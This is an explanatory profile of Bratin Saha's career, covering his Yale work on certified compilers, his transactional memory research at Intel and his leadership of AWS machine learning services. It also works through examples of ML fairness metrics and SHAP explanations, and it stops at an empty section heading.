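# Bratin Saha's career in computing and artificial intelligence

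## Research at Yale and Intel, and the move to Nvidia

Bratin Saha earned a doctorate in computer science at Yale in 2002, worked at the chipmaker Intel from 2002 to 2016, and then spent two years at Nvidia, which designs graphics and AI processors. From 2018 to 2024 he was a vice president for machine learning at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. He then ran product and technology at DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud company, until November 2025. Since 1 December 2025 he has been chief executive of NTT DATA AIVista, a new AI company within the Japanese IT-services group NTT DATA.

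In cloud computing, customers run their programs on a provider's machines and pay for what they use, instead of buying and maintaining their own. Much of what Saha later sold this way was machine learning (ML), which builds software models whose behaviour comes from data rather than written rules. A bank that wants to catch fraud could write a rule that flags every large transfer from a new account. With machine learning, it would instead give a program thousands of past transfers, each marked as legitimate or fraudulent. The program would adjust its internal numbers until its predictions matched the known answers, and the adjusted program would be the model.

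Saha's research dealt with two older problems, how to show that a program is safe to run and how to keep multiple processors from interfering with each other's work.

### Education and the Yale research

Saha has a bachelor's degree in computer science from the Indian Institute of Technology at Kharagpur, according to Korn Ferry's *The AI Messenger* (2026), a magazine profile that also calls him an alumnus of Harvard Business School. The Conference Board's *Bratin Saha, Ph.D*, a speaker's page from his AWS years, says he attended Harvard's General Management Program, a course for working executives that does not lead to an MBA.

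There is better evidence for Saha's Yale doctorate than a biography. *Zhong Shao*, an entry in the Mathematics Genealogy Project's database of doctoral advisers, lists Saha among Shao's Yale students, with the year 2002. The dissertation is also public. In *A Type System For Certified Runtime Type Analysis*, Saha (2002) thanks Shao as his adviser and acknowledges funding from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the US National Science Foundation.

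In programming, a type is a label for the kind of value that part of a program handles, such as a whole number, a piece of text, or a function from whole numbers to whole numbers. A compiler, which translates a programmer's text into machine instructions, uses types to catch mistakes such as dividing a name by a number. A conventional compiler then discards the types, so whoever runs the machine code has to trust that the compiler introduced no errors. A certifying compiler also produces a proof that the code obeys some safety rule, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the code. Saha points out that checking such a proof is much easier than proving a whole compiler correct, and that it lets people accept code from sources they do not trust.

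Necula and Lee had introduced this idea in 1996 under the name proof-carrying code. The contribution of Saha's group at Yale is clearest in *A Type System for Certified Binaries*, a paper he wrote with Shao, Valery Trifonov and Nikolaos Papaspyrou. They presented the first version at a conference in 2002. They observed that most existing certifying compilers proved only simple properties: that a program keeps to its own memory and jumps only to legitimate places in its code. The Yale group wanted a compiler to carry proofs of almost any property a programmer could state in logic.

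They started from a known correspondence between logic and programming, in which a proposition is a type and a proof of it is an expression of that type. A proof of "P and Q" is a pair containing a proof of P and a proof of Q. A proof of "P implies Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. Checking a proof then amounts to checking types, which compilers already do.

Their running example is a prime number. A certified prime could simply be a pair: a number *v* and a proof that *v* is prime. Trouble begins with functions. Suppose the guarantee is that a function *f* always turns primes into primes:

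∀x. Prime(x) ⊃ Prime(f(x))

To check a proof of this, the type checker may have to run *f* to compute *f(x)*. If *f* never finishes, as sometimes happens with real programs, the check might never finish either.

Shao and colleagues got round this by separating the language of proofs from the language of programs. The proof language has its own numbers and allows only computations that are certain to end. A special type, snat(n), links the two sides: a program value has the type snat(n) only if it equals the number *n* in the proof language. A certified prime then has the type

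∃n:Nat. ∃t:Prime(n). snat(n)

In words, there is a number *n* and a proof *t* that *n* is prime, and the value is equal to *n*. The proof is needed only during checking, so the running program carries just a single integer. The same method works for a function *f* that may run forever. The programmer writes a function *g* in the proof language that gives the same result as *f* whenever *f* finishes, and proves that *g* maps primes to primes. This guarantees only that if *f* returns an answer for a prime, the answer is prime.

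Primes are a toy example, but the method has practical uses. A program that carries a proof that an index falls inside an array can skip the usual check at run time. The group also showed how to apply two standard compiler transformations to a program without rewriting its proofs. Earlier methods would have required rewriting them, which is impractical when proofs are large.

All this was a design, with mathematical proofs that it was sound. The group had a prototype in FLINT, Shao's research compiler, but conceded that a realistic version still needed, among other things, a more efficient way to store proofs. Saha's dissertation extended the design to programs that inspect types while they run. One such program is a garbage collector, which frees memory no longer in use and so must handle every kind of data. Systems normally rely on the collector without checking it, but Saha showed that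 his type system could check the central copying routine of one.

### Transactional memory at Intel

At Intel, Saha joined a research laboratory and worked on a programming problem created by the company's own multicore processors. Power consumption had begun to limit the speed of a single processor, so chipmakers were putting several processor cores on one chip. A program gains from the extra cores only if it splits its work into threads, sequences of instructions that run at the same time, and these threads usually share memory. If two threads each add 1 to a counter at 10, both may read 10 and write 11, so one addition is lost.

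The traditional remedy is a lock. A thread acquires the lock before it touches the data, and other threads wait until that thread releases it. One lock around a large data structure is easy to write, but it leaves the extra cores idle while threads wait. Many small locks allow more parallel work but risk deadlock, in which one thread holds lock A and waits for B while another holds B and waits for A.

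Operations that use locks are also hard to combine safely, as Saha, Ali-Reza Adl-Tabatabai of Intel and Christos Kozyrakis of Stanford explained in *Unlocking Concurrency* (ACM Queue, 2006). Their example is a program that moves an entry from one table to another, during which no other thread may find the entry missing from both tables. Separate locks within each table can't guarantee this, however well designed they are. The programmer has to either put one big lock around both tables or work with each table's internal locking code and risk deadlock.

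Transactional memory borrows its answer from databases. The programmer marks a block of code as atomic, and the system guarantees that the block takes effect all at once or not at all. Software transactional memory (STM) does this on ordinary hardware. In slides for a 2006 talk, Saha (2006), in *Software Transactional Memory*, took a block containing the single statement B = A + 5. The compiler turns it into four steps:

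1. `stmStart()` opens the transaction.
2. `stmRead(A)` fetches A and records the fetch.
3. `stmWrite(B, …)` stores the sum in B and records the change.
4. `stmCommit()` checks for conflicts and makes the result final.

In a second example from the same slides, two threads conflict. The object foo holds the values 9 and 7, and the object bar holds 0 and 0. Thread 1 copies foo into bar while Thread 2 reads both values of bar. Thread 2 should get either (0, 0) or (9, 7), depending on which thread goes first, but never a mixture. Every object has a version number, which starts here at 3 for foo and 5 for bar.

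Suppose thread 2 reads the first value of bar, which is 0, and records bar's version number, 5. Thread 1 then reads foo, locks bar, saves bar's old values in an undo log and writes 9 and 7 directly into bar. Thread 2 tries to read bar's second value but has to wait because bar is locked. Thread 1 commits and releases bar with a new version number, 7. Thread 2 now reads the second value, also 7, and so holds the forbidden mixture (0, 7). When thread 2 tries to commit, the version it recorded no longer matches bar's, so the system discards the attempt and runs the block again. This time thread 2 reads (9, 7). The programmer wrote no locks and never sees the failed attempt.

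The system behind these slides was McRT-STM, part of an experimental Intel runtime for C and C++ programs. *McRT-STM* (2006) describes how Saha, Adl-Tabatabai and colleagues built several versions of most components, measured them against each other, and based the design on the results. For example, using version numbers for reads outperformed read locks by an order of magnitude. A read lock forces every reader to write to a shared location, which slows the memory caches of all the other processors.

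Their least orthodox decision concerned waiting. Most earlier systems went to great lengths to ensure that a stalled thread could never hold up another. The Intel group had tried that too, found that too many transactions failed and had to restart, and went back to letting transactions wait for locks inside the system. This brings back the possibility of deadlock, so a transaction that has waited too long gives up and starts over. The group expected this to be rare on the strength of a result from database research, by which the probability of deadlock is proportional to

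N·W⁴ / L²

where N is the number of transactions running at once, W the average number of locks that each one takes, and L the total number of locks available. With many thousands of objects and short transactions the fraction is tiny. They admitted that programs may not use memory the way databases do, and treated the formula as a starting point.

The test machine was an IBM server with 16 Xeon processors running at 2.2 GHz. Four of the five workloads were common data structures, on which the threads performed about 64,000 lookups and updates. The fifth was a real program, the mail server sendmail.

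| Workload | Result of McRT-STM against locks |
|---|---|
| Hash table, 80% updates | Slower than one lock per bucket: about 1.8 times the running time on 16 processors, with a smaller gap when lookups are more frequent |
| Self-balancing binary tree | Faster than a single lock when updates are few; rebalancing near the root causes conflicts |
| B-tree (a structure common in databases), 80% updates | Faster than locks; fewer than 0.5% of operations had to restart |
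| Sorted linked list | Faster than a single lock when updates are few, about equal when they are many |
| Sendmail with a spam filter | About equal, on up to eight threads |

Small locks clearly performed best only on the hash table. On the tree and the linked list, they performed an order of magnitude worse than either alternative, because each operation had to take so many of them.

Sendmail is the most realistic of the five tests, but also an undemanding one. The program spent only about 10% of its time in the sections that locks had protected, so even if transactions had doubled the time spent there, the whole run would have taken only about a tenth longer. Saha and colleagues called the result preliminary evidence.

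### The "research toy" dispute

In ACM Queue, Saha and his co-authors put the overhead of software transactional memory (STM) at 40 to 50% over lock-based code on a single thread. They also acknowledged that a transaction has no satisfactory way to undo an action such as sending data over a network. In June 2008, Saha and five co-authors also published *Kicking the tires of software transactional memory: why the going gets tough* (Yoo, Ni and colleagues, 2008).

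The harshest criticism came that November, when Calin Cascaval and six co-authors published an article in *Communications of the ACM* on why STM was "only a research toy". The Intel paper had measured transactions against locks, whereas Cascaval's group measured them against plain sequential code, which runs on one thread and needs no protection. That is a harder standard and arguably the right one, since programmers split up a program to make it finish sooner. It also exposes STM's basic overhead, because a read that takes one instruction in ordinary code requires a call to a record-keeping routine inside a transaction.

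The critics ran three programs from a standard test suite, and a smaller test, on up to eight threads. Dragojević, Felber and colleagues restated some of the figures in *Why STM can be more than a Research Toy*, a reply they first circulated in 2009. A simulated travel-booking system was slower on eight threads than the sequential version on one, and it stopped gaining speed after four. A gene-sequencing program ran faster on eight threads, but only by about 2.5 times.

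The reply used a newer system, SwissTM, on 17 workloads and two larger machines. With all the calls placed by hand, transactional code ran up to 29 times as fast as sequential code on a machine with 64 hardware threads and up to 9 times as fast on one with 16, with averages of 9.1 and 3.4. In the version published in *Communications of the ACM*, *Why STM Can Be More Than A Research Toy* (2011), the group attributed the disagreement to three causes. Cascaval's settings made threads collide more often than the suite's defaults did, his hardware supported fewer threads, and his systems were less efficient than SwissTM. The group also tried other systems, including McRT-STM, and reached the same general conclusion.

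Both sides had a point, and the results in the reply partly support the critics. Transactions were supposed to appeal to programmers because the compiler does the work. When Dragojević's group let Intel's compiler insert the calls, and also had the system protect data that a thread takes out of shared use, the average speedup on 16 threads fell from 3.4 times to 1.7 times. None of the test programs needed that protection, so it slowed them without any benefit, and most of them used transactions far more heavily than everyday software would. Even so, a speedup of 1.7 times is modest for 16 threads. STM made many programs faster, but the convenience that made it attractive took away much of the gain.

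### From research to products

In 2006 Saha was a senior staff researcher at Intel and, according to his author's note in ACM Queue, one of the architects of synchronisation and locking in the company's next generation of processors. Ten years later he was managing product development. His last Intel post, according to CRN's *AWS’ AI And GenAI Leader Leaves For DigitalOcean As New CTO*, was senior director of software development for image processing, on products for Android, Linux and Windows. It is unclear when he moved from research to products, but his publications suggest it may have been around 2011. The newest papers in dblp's *Bratin Saha*, an entry in a public index of computer science, date from that year. One of them, which he wrote alone, is close to product work because it deals with reusable drivers, the software that lets an operating system control a device.

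At Nvidia, Saha was a vice president for two years. He led software infrastructure for the company's AI, graphics and mobile product lines, as well as functional safety for self-driving cars. CRN took this account from Saha's own LinkedIn profile. Functional safety means preventing harm from malfunctions. For example, if a chip in the car returns a corrupted result, the system must detect the error and bring the car to a safe state before anyone gets hurt.

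His official biographies, the profiles that he or his employers supply to conferences and the press, also credit him with more than 70 patents and more than 30 papers. Patent Leaderboard's *Bratin Saha*, a page in an index of US patents, supports the patent claim, listing 81 under his name, 69 of them with Intel and only 5 with Amazon. Several come directly from the work on transactional memory, including a 2009 patent on detecting conflicts object by object. The most recent in Patent Leaderboard's *Issued Patents All Time* is from April 2024 and covers a fault-tolerant service for running ML models on specialised chips.

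dblp lists 30 papers by Saha, 6 in journals and 24 at conferences, though an index of this kind can easily miss one or two. All 30 appeared before he joined Nvidia or AWS.

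## Running machine learning services at AWS, 2018 to 2024

Saha joined Amazon Web Services (AWS) in 2018 to run Amazon SageMaker, which the company had launched in November 2017. The service lets customers build, train and run their own machine learning models on Amazon's computers. Over six years, Saha took charge of most of what AWS sold as machine learning and AI. Some profiles describe him as the creator of that business, which is only partly true.

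### A widening remit

Saha's title changed little for most of this time, but the list of services he ran kept growing. The earliest list is probably on an undated speaker's page from SIFMA, a trade association for the US securities industry. Besides SageMaker, it includes Ground Truth and Mechanical Turk, which customers use to get people to label data. It also includes AWS's deep learning software and Neo, a tool that adapts a finished model to particular hardware. His 2021 biography for MIT Technology Review adds Edge Manager, which manages models on devices outside the data centre.

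All of these were tools for people who build models. A later biography for the events company Foundry, also undated, adds finished products such as Personalize for recommendations, Forecast for predicting demand and CodeGuru for reviewing code. In late 2022 Saha said on Futurum Group's webcast *The Six Five On the Road with Bratin Saha from AWS* that he ran all of AWS's AI and machine learning businesses. The notice for his March 2024 talk at the University of California, Irvine, *Scaling Generative AI in the Enterprise*, describes his job similarly. By the time he left that June, his title also covered data infrastructure, according to CRN.

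A more senior executive, Swami Sivasubramanian, was also responsible for this work. He was vice president of AWS machine learning in 2019, according to Amazon Science's *Swami Sivasubramanian*, and by December 2022 was vice president of database, analytics and machine learning, according to BizTech's *AWS re:Invent 2022* (2022). At that year's re:Invent, the company's annual conference, Sivasubramanian gave a keynote and announced new SageMaker features for maps and satellite images. Later the same day, Saha led a session for customers on AI and machine learning. The titles suggest that Saha ran the ML services within Sivasubramanian's larger organisation, although an organisation chart would be stronger evidence.

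### Three layers of service

In the 2022 session, Saha sorted AWS's customers by how much they wanted to build themselves. The bottom layer of AWS's services is for companies with unusual needs that want to assemble their own ML systems. AWS rents them processors, including its own Trainium and Inferentia chips, and the basic software to run on them. Meta is an example, though it is as much a partner as a customer. Its engineers maintain PyTorch, a free software library that many researchers use to write their models. According to Amazon Science's *AWS VP Bratin Saha*, they worked with AWS to make PyTorch run on the Amazon chips. Without that work, customers who use PyTorch would have had little reason to rent the chips.

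SageMaker is the middle layer, where Saha placed most customers. In this layer, AWS runs the machines and the customer builds the model. In the Futurum Group interview, he said the drug company AstraZeneca had cut its lead time for machine learning from three months to one day by moving to SageMaker. He did not explain what the lead time measured. A large company could plausibly take three months to start a project, but cutting that to one day is a very different claim from producing a useful medical model in one day.

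Customers of the top layer send data to a finished AI service and get an answer back, without building a model. Pennymac, a US mortgage lender, uses one called Textract, which reads documents. According to Saha, a mortgage file can run to 500 pages, and extracting information from such files takes about 20 of the 45 days needed to close a loan. Pennymac had spent hours a day on its documents and could now process a 3,000-page file in under five minutes. Older template-based methods fail at this job because forms differ and people write on them by hand. A newer feature for lenders flags pages that a person should check, such as those missing a signature.

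One company can use several layers. Cerner, a health-records company, built a model in SageMaker to predict congestive heart failure up to 15 months before symptoms, and used a ready-made speech service to take doctors' notes. Both examples come from an AWS-sponsored interview in MIT SMR Connections.

### How a model passes through SageMaker

In the bank fraud example, investigators will already have labelled some past transfers. Ground Truth can show each of the others to a person and record the answer. That person should be an employee, because bank records are confidential. For material that isn't confidential, such as street photographs, a customer can use Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks.

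Then the bank has to clean the data by removing duplicates, converting currencies and dealing with missing dates. Saha put this at 80% of the work in an interview reported in *Amazon SageMaker helps lead machine learning models to the edge* (Amy-Vogt, 2020), on a technology news site. AWS sponsored that interview too. With Data Wrangler, which AWS added to SageMaker in 2020, an analyst can connect to the bank's databases, try out the cleaning steps on screen and save them as a job that runs automatically on new data.

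A specialist can choose the training method and settings, while an analyst without that knowledge can use Autopilot. The tool detects from the data that the question has two possible answers, fraud or no fraud. It trains and tunes hundreds of candidate models, from logistic regression (a standard statistical method) to neural networks. It then ranks them by several measures, according to AWS's product page.

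The bank needs several measures because accuracy alone can mislead. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 transfers are fraudulent. A model that never flags anything is right 99% of the time and useless. A better model flags 120 transfers, of which 80 are fraudulent. Its accuracy is 99.4%, hardly higher, but two other measures show its value:

precision = 80 / 120 ≈ 67%

recall = 80 / 100 = 80%

Precision is the share of flagged transfers that are fraudulent, and recall is the share of all fraudulent transfers that the model flags. The useless model has a recall of zero. Raising recall usually also stops more honest payments, so the choice between two good models depends on how much each kind of mistake costs the bank.

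A fraud model like this can train on a single machine. Models with billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, need many processors at once. In 2020 AWS added two methods of dividing the work. Data parallelism saves time by giving each processor a copy of the model and a different part of the data. Model parallelism splits the model across processors when it is too big for one processor's memory.

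Once the bank has chosen a model, SageMaker places it on a server with its own network address, called an endpoint. The bank's payment software sends the details of each new transfer to the endpoint and receives a fraud score. Before a new version replaces the old one, the bank can try it on live requests, using a feature that AWS announced in late 2022. The bank never has to set up hardware, install security patches or make backups. *Data science projects development with Amazon SageMaker* (Demchenko, Chertov and colleagues, 2024) calls this "fully managed".

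The bank still has to monitor the model, because fraudsters change their methods and the transfers that arrive in June may differ from the January transfers used to train it. This change is called drift. To detect it, the bank keeps samples of the model's inputs and predictions and compares them with the training data. When they no longer match, the bank labels newer transfers and retrains the model. Edge Manager does the sampling for models on remote devices. Clarify, another tool from 2020, shows which facts about a transfer led to its score, so an investigator can see whether the score depended on the amount, the hour or the age of the account.

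### How fast the business grew

The available customer figures all come from AWS, most of them from Saha. In December 2020 he said that customers had gone from running tens of models to hundreds of thousands, and that one customer had more than a million. AWS had added over 50 features to SageMaker in the previous year.

Two years later he said that SageMaker had tens of thousands of customers. They were building millions of models and generating trillions of predictions a month, according to the statement that BizTech quoted. At the same conference he said that more than 100,000 customers used AWS for machine learning, a total that includes all three layers. AWS did not define a customer, so the total may count a firm that sends a few recordings to a transcription service the same as a bank that relies much more heavily on AWS by running its fraud checks on SageMaker.

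Saha also told Futurum Group that more customers did machine learning on AWS than anywhere else, but he gave no figures for Microsoft or Google. Amazon Science's *Amazon SageMaker's fifth birthday*, also from late 2022, calls SageMaker one of the fastest-growing services in AWS's history without giving a growth rate, and a new service can grow fast in percentage terms while it is still small.

There is even less evidence on revenue. CRN wrote in 2024 that Saha had helped build a "multibillion-dollar generative AI business", and Korn Ferry described AWS's AI services as "multibillion-dollar" two years later. Neither gives an amount, a year or a source in Amazon's accounts. CRN also counts SageMaker as part of that business, although it predates the boom in generative AI (software that produces text, images or code) by several years. The phrase may well be accurate, but it doesn't show how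 much of the revenue came from services Saha ran.

Saha gave others much of the credit for the growth. He told Amazon Science that AWS engineers had made the standard ML software run very efficiently, that Amazon had decades of experience with recommendations and demand forecasting, and that AWS kept adding tools. AWS also had the advantage of being the largest cloud provider, with 31% of the market in 2024 against Microsoft's 25% and Google's 11%, according to CRN. Many potential SageMaker customers already stored their data on AWS and only had to turn on one more service.

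### Who built it

Profiles of Saha differ in how much of this they attribute to him.

| Profile | Wording |
|---|---|
| MIT Technology Review, 2021 | "built one of the fastest growing services in AWS history" |
| AWS's *Dr. Bratin Saha*, 2023 | "helped build one of the fastest-growing businesses in the company's history" |
| CRN, 2024 | "led the creation of one of the fastest-growing AWS businesses" |
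| Korn Ferry, 2026 | "helped scale" AI services "from zero to a multibillion-dollar business" |

Saha did not create SageMaker, which Andy Jassy, then the chief executive of AWS, announced in November 2017, before Saha arrived. Jassy announced it along with four ready-made services for transcription, translation, text analysis and video analysis. The first version already included common ML algorithms, automatic tuning and easy deployment, which cover the middle of the process that the bank's model goes through. Jassy also said at the launch that AWS aimed to open machine learning to ordinary software developers, as Enterprise Management Associates' *AWS re:Invent 2017 Big Time Machine Learning Highlights* (2017) reported.

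Other people also have a claim to the early work. Kumar Venkateswar headed product management for SageMaker and worked on its launch, according to his USENIX conference biography. He had earlier worked on features for Amazon Machine Learning, an older AWS service, so AWS's machine learning business predated 2018. The trade magazine Machine Design credits Sivasubramanian with starting AWS's stack of machine learning software, from algorithms through platform services to finished applications, which is close to the three layers that Saha later presented.

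"Led the creation" is easier to defend if it refers to the business rather than the product, though AWS's own phrase, "helped build", fits best. SageMaker was new in 2018 and, Saha told Amazon Science, had entered the market behind several competitors. Turning a first version into something that tens of thousands of companies use takes years of engineering and selling, and Saha was in charge for most of that time.

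His clearest contribution is the long series of products that AWS launched while he ran its machine learning services. Data Wrangler, Clarify and Edge Manager came out in 2020. SageMaker Canvas followed in 2021, for business analysts who do not program. According to Amazon's launch announcement (2021), analysts select a data source and prepare the data on screen, and Canvas builds and trains a model.

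In 2022, Saha promoted services including CodeWhisperer, a coding assistant that suggests code based on a programmer's description in ordinary language and the program so far. Amazon said it also used automated reasoning, in which a computer checks logical arguments, to make the suggestions secure. This is similar to Saha's research at Yale, where the compiler supplied a proof of safety along with the program. Saha expected such tools to eventually make it unnecessary for customers to know how to code.

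Amazon Omics, from the same year, stores genetic data and finds where a patient's genome differs from a reference. Saha said that AWS supplied the storage and computing and left medical discoveries to its healthcare customers. He also said that about 90% of the plans for new products came from customers' requests, which makes it even harder to attribute any one product to one executive.

Credit for AWS's main generative AI products is the most widely shared. Amazon Bedrock gives customers access to large, general-purpose AI models from several companies, and Amazon Q is an assistant for workers and programmers. CRN wrote that Saha "helped build" both, which is plausible given his responsibilities, but there is no good evidence that he had the main role in either. Sivasubramanian's responsibilities also included machine learning, and products of this size involve many teams.

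### The Harvard case studies

Saha's strongest claim to outside recognition is that Harvard Business School wrote three case studies in 2022 about his work at AWS. AWS stated this in its 2023 biography of him, the notice for his Irvine talk repeats it, and he mentioned the cases to Korn Ferry. None of these sources gives a title or an author for the cases. Their descriptions of the subject also differ slightly. The Irvine notice says the cases are about how he built the business, while Saha said they are about "the work at AWS".

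A business school case describes a decision or a company for students to debate, and its authors often rely on interviews with the managers involved. Three cases on one business would show that Harvard faculty found it worth teaching, but would not verify AWS's revenue or establish how much of the growth was due to Saha. He also has ties to the school, where he graduated from an executive course and was an executive fellow by 2024.

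Saha told Korn Ferry that he had learned at AWS to pay attention to customers' problems, build on lasting advantages and "nail before you scale". He said a product has to work properly before a company expands it, even though in a fast-moving market it is tempting to win a few customers quickly and pile up trial projects.

### Departure and succession

Saha left AWS in June 2024 to run product and technology at DigitalOcean. Matt Garman replaced Adam Selipsky as chief executive of AWS the same month.

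The closest match to a successor is Baskar Sridharan, who had spent nearly six years at Google and 16 at Microsoft. His speaker biography for the conference session *What's Next In Generative AI?* gives his title as AWS's vice president for AI/ML and data services and infrastructure, which is almost the same as Saha's last title, but does not name a predecessor. He oversees services including SageMaker and Bedrock, along with EMR, Athena and Glue, which store, search and process large amounts of data. The "data infrastructure" in Saha's title probably also referred to those last three.

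## His public case for scaling and governing machine learning

While he ran AWS's machine learning services, Saha also promoted them in public. From about 2021 he argued that companies should stop building each model as a one-off and instead use a standard, repeatable process, an approach he called the industrialization of machine learning. A company with thousands of models also needs governance, which means controlling who may change a model, recording what each one is for, and checking that it still works and treats people fairly. AWS sold tools for both scaling and governance, but Saha talked far more about scaling.

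### From demos to an assembly line

In a phone interview from about 2021, Saha told VentureBeat that machine learning can produce compelling demos that are expensive, can't be repeated and bring little business value. To move past demos, he said, a company needs good data and a standard set of software and hardware. He said the cloud helps because every team can work with the same rules, tools and processes. He also said one AWS customer wanted to deploy a million models, although he had said earlier that one customer already had more than a million.

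VentureBeat cautioned that Saha had a vested interest in the success of Amazon's AI services. That interest matters most where he moves from recommending standard tools to recommending the cloud, since a company can also standardise on machines it owns. VentureBeat noted that many companies use both the cloud and their own machines. It also cited surveys that attribute failed AI projects to a lack of executive support, which better tools would do little to fix.

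Saha gave a fuller version at re:Invent that year. In AWS's *Accelerate innovation with machine learning* (2021), a recording of the talk, he compared machine learning with carmaking, which the assembly line turned from a craft into mass production, and with software, which spread once programmers had standard tools. Machine learning needed three things to follow them:

- computing hardware and software designed for machine learning, to keep the cost of each model down
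- specialised tools, including ones for debugging, managing projects and detecting bias
- automation of the whole workflow, often called MLOps (machine learning operations)

AWS sold all three. The terms were not quite settled, since the summary of a podcast he recorded the same month, TWIML's *re:Invent Roundup 2021 with Bratin Saha* (2021), describes industrialization as part of MLOps rather than the reverse.

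The comparison with cars is limited because a car factory makes many copies of one design, while a bank's fraud and loan models learn from different data and can fail in different ways. A company can standardise how it builds and tests them, but someone still has to decide what to test each model for.

In June 2022, Saha spoke at re:MARS, an Amazon conference on machine learning, automation, robotics and space. He said in Futurum Group's *The M in re:MARS* that customers had deployed perhaps half a dozen or a dozen models four or five years earlier, and that some now wanted to deploy tens of thousands. To handle this growth, he recommended automating the steps of a project, making them repeatable and building in checks to reduce errors. He named SageMaker Pipelines, which runs those steps in a fixed order.

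A simple calculation supports him. Suppose an engineer who deploys models by hand makes a mistake with one in every hundred. A company with 12 models will probably see no mistakes, but one with 20,000 should expect about 200. An automated pipeline could clean the latest data, train the model, measure its recall and stop if recall is below 80%.

That prevents slips, but not errors in the company's assumptions. If a bank's investigators have labelled one type of fraud as legitimate, the pipeline will train every new model on the wrong labels. The recall test will pass those models, because it uses the same labels.

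### Responsible AI at re:Invent 2022

In his next re:Invent talk, AWS's *Innovate with AI/ML to transform your business* (2022), Saha defined industrialization as the standardization of machine learning tools and infrastructure. He illustrated this with his earlier work on self-driving cars. When his managers asked when the cars would work, he would joke that they had to be 18 before they could drive by themselves. In hindsight, he said, his team had lacked an industrial-scale system for improving its models quickly and reliably. The anecdote is no evidence that better tools were the main thing missing, though they would surely have sped up each round of training.

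Anand Victor, a guest speaker who ran machine learning development for Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, gave a more useful example. He said colleagues had doubted whether SageMaker could handle Alexa's most important speech model securely, and admitted they were right. To fix the gaps, his team and AWS added an isolated network, detailed permission controls and a secure browser for staff working with the data. Even inside Amazon, the standard product needed more governance before it was suitable for sensitive data.

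Responsible AI was the fifth of the six trends in the talk, and Saha spent about three minutes of the 65-minute session on it. He divided it into six parts. Fairness meant that a system must "operate equally for all users" regardless of race, religion, gender and other factors. Explainability meant that people can understand how the system works, and robustness meant having a way to ensure it works reliably. The other parts were privacy and security, governance (mechanisms to make sure people follow responsible practices) and transparency towards customers.

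He also announced a free course on fairness and bias, with more than nine hours of tutorials, and AI Service Cards, documents in which AWS describes the design and performance of its own finished services. The first three cards covered Textract, Transcribe and Rekognition, which analyses images. In a blog post, AWS presented the cards as a complement to its existing developer guides and blog posts, and listed Clarify and Model Monitor separately as tools for detecting bias and reviewing a model's predictions.

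Saha's best-known phrase on the subject, "purpose-built governance tools", comes from a press release that BizTech quoted alongside the talk. The tools were Role Manager, Model Cards and Model Dashboard, and he mentioned none of them on stage.

### Generative AI, 2023 and 2024

In 2023 Saha's talks shifted to generative AI, and his customers' main worry became confidentiality. A company that adapts a general-purpose model to its own business has to train it further on confidential material, which it does not want other users to see. In SiliconANGLE's October interview *Generative AI and evolving enterprise needs* (2023), Saha said that customers who do this in Amazon Bedrock get a private copy of the model, and that their data never enters the base model that others use. He also argued for a choice of models and methods, because a well-written prompt is enough for some tasks while others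 need further training or a specialised model.

The following month he spoke at re:Invent again, in a session that Pluralsight's *AWS re:Invent 2023* (2023) lists as "Innovate faster with generative AI". AWS's summary gives five things to consider when building such applications: responsible AI, a flexible choice of models, the company's own data, fast infrastructure and ready-made applications.

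In the abstract for his March 2024 talk at the University of California, Irvine, Saha promised to cover the trends behind AI, how companies use it and the technical challenges of scaling it up. Neither that abstract nor the nearly identical one for his undated conference talk, *Enterprise Scale Generative AI*, mentions risk or governance, though he may have discussed either subject in the talks themselves.

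### Testing a model for bias with Clarify

AWS launched Clarify, the oldest of the four governance tools, in December 2020. ITPro's *What is Amazon's anti-AI bias tool SageMaker Clarify?* recounts that the Black Lives Matter protests had led companies to withdraw facial recognition products that year. Clarify measures bias in both the training data and the finished model's predictions, and it explains individual predictions.

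Suppose a bank trains a model to approve or refuse loans and wants to compare two groups of applicants. According to AWS's *Fairness, model explainability and bias detection with SageMaker Clarify*, the bank supplies its data and a file that specifies the analysis. It also names the model if the analysis tests predictions. Clarify then starts a temporary copy of the model, sends it the applications, collects the predictions, calculates the results, deletes the copy and writes a report.

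The first test needs only the bank's past decisions. If its staff approved 58% of group A and 48% of group B, the gap in the data is 0.10. The second test uses the model's predictions. Say the model approves 600 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 225 of 500 from group B. Clarify calls the gap between the two approval rates the difference in positive proportions in predicted labels, or DPPL:

DPPL = 600/1,000 − 225/500 = 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15

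The model has widened the gap from 10 percentage points to 15. That is worth knowing, and the bank could easily have missed it by looking only at the model's overall accuracy. It still doesn't tell the bank whether 15 points is too many. Suppose that the bank now splits the applicants by income:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 480 of 600 approved (80%) | 120 of 150 approved (80%) |
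| Lower income | 120 of 400 approved (30%) | 105 of 350 approved (30%) |
| All applicants | 600 of 1,000 approved (60%) | 225 of 500 approved (45%) |

The model approves both groups at the same rate at each income level. The whole gap arises because fewer people in group B have higher incomes. One manager could reasonably call the model fair because it treats people with the same income alike. Another could object that incomes reflect past discrimination or are a poor guide to who will repay.

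The bank can't satisfy both managers. To bring DPPL down to zero without refusing anyone in group A, it would have to approve 75 more people in group B. If all 75 were lower-income applicants, the bank would approve 180 of the 350 lower-income applicants in group B, or 51%, compared with 30% of people in group A with similar incomes.

The choice of measure affects how bad the result looks. Approval rates of 60% for group A and 45% for group B give the same DPPL as rates of 20% and 5%, but group B's rate is three quarters of group A's in the first case and only one quarter in the second. Clarify can also report this ratio, which it calls disparate impact. AWS acknowledges in its documentation that social, legal and other non-technical considerations may guide the choice of measure. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* advises customers to set their own limits, such as the largest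 acceptable gap between groups.

### Explaining a single decision

For individual decisions, Clarify uses SHAP, a free software library that divides a prediction among the facts behind it. The method comes from game theory, where the corresponding quantities are called Shapley values. Take a loan model that uses just two facts, income and employment, and gives an average applicant a score of 0.50. One applicant has a low income but a steady job, and scores 0.36. The scores with only some of the facts known are:

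| Facts known | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 |
| Income only | 0.30 |
| Employment only | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.36 |

If income comes first, it lowers the score by 0.20 and employment then raises it by 0.06. If employment comes first, it raises the score by 0.10 and income then lowers it by 0.24. SHAP averages over the two orders:

income = (−0.20 − 0.24) / 2 = −0.22

employment = (0.06 + 0.10) / 2 = +0.08

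Together they account for the whole difference from the average: 0.50 − 0.22 + 0.08 = 0.36. A loan officer can now tell the applicant that low income was the main reason for the refusal. The managers disagreed about whether it was a good reason.

### Permissions, records and monitoring

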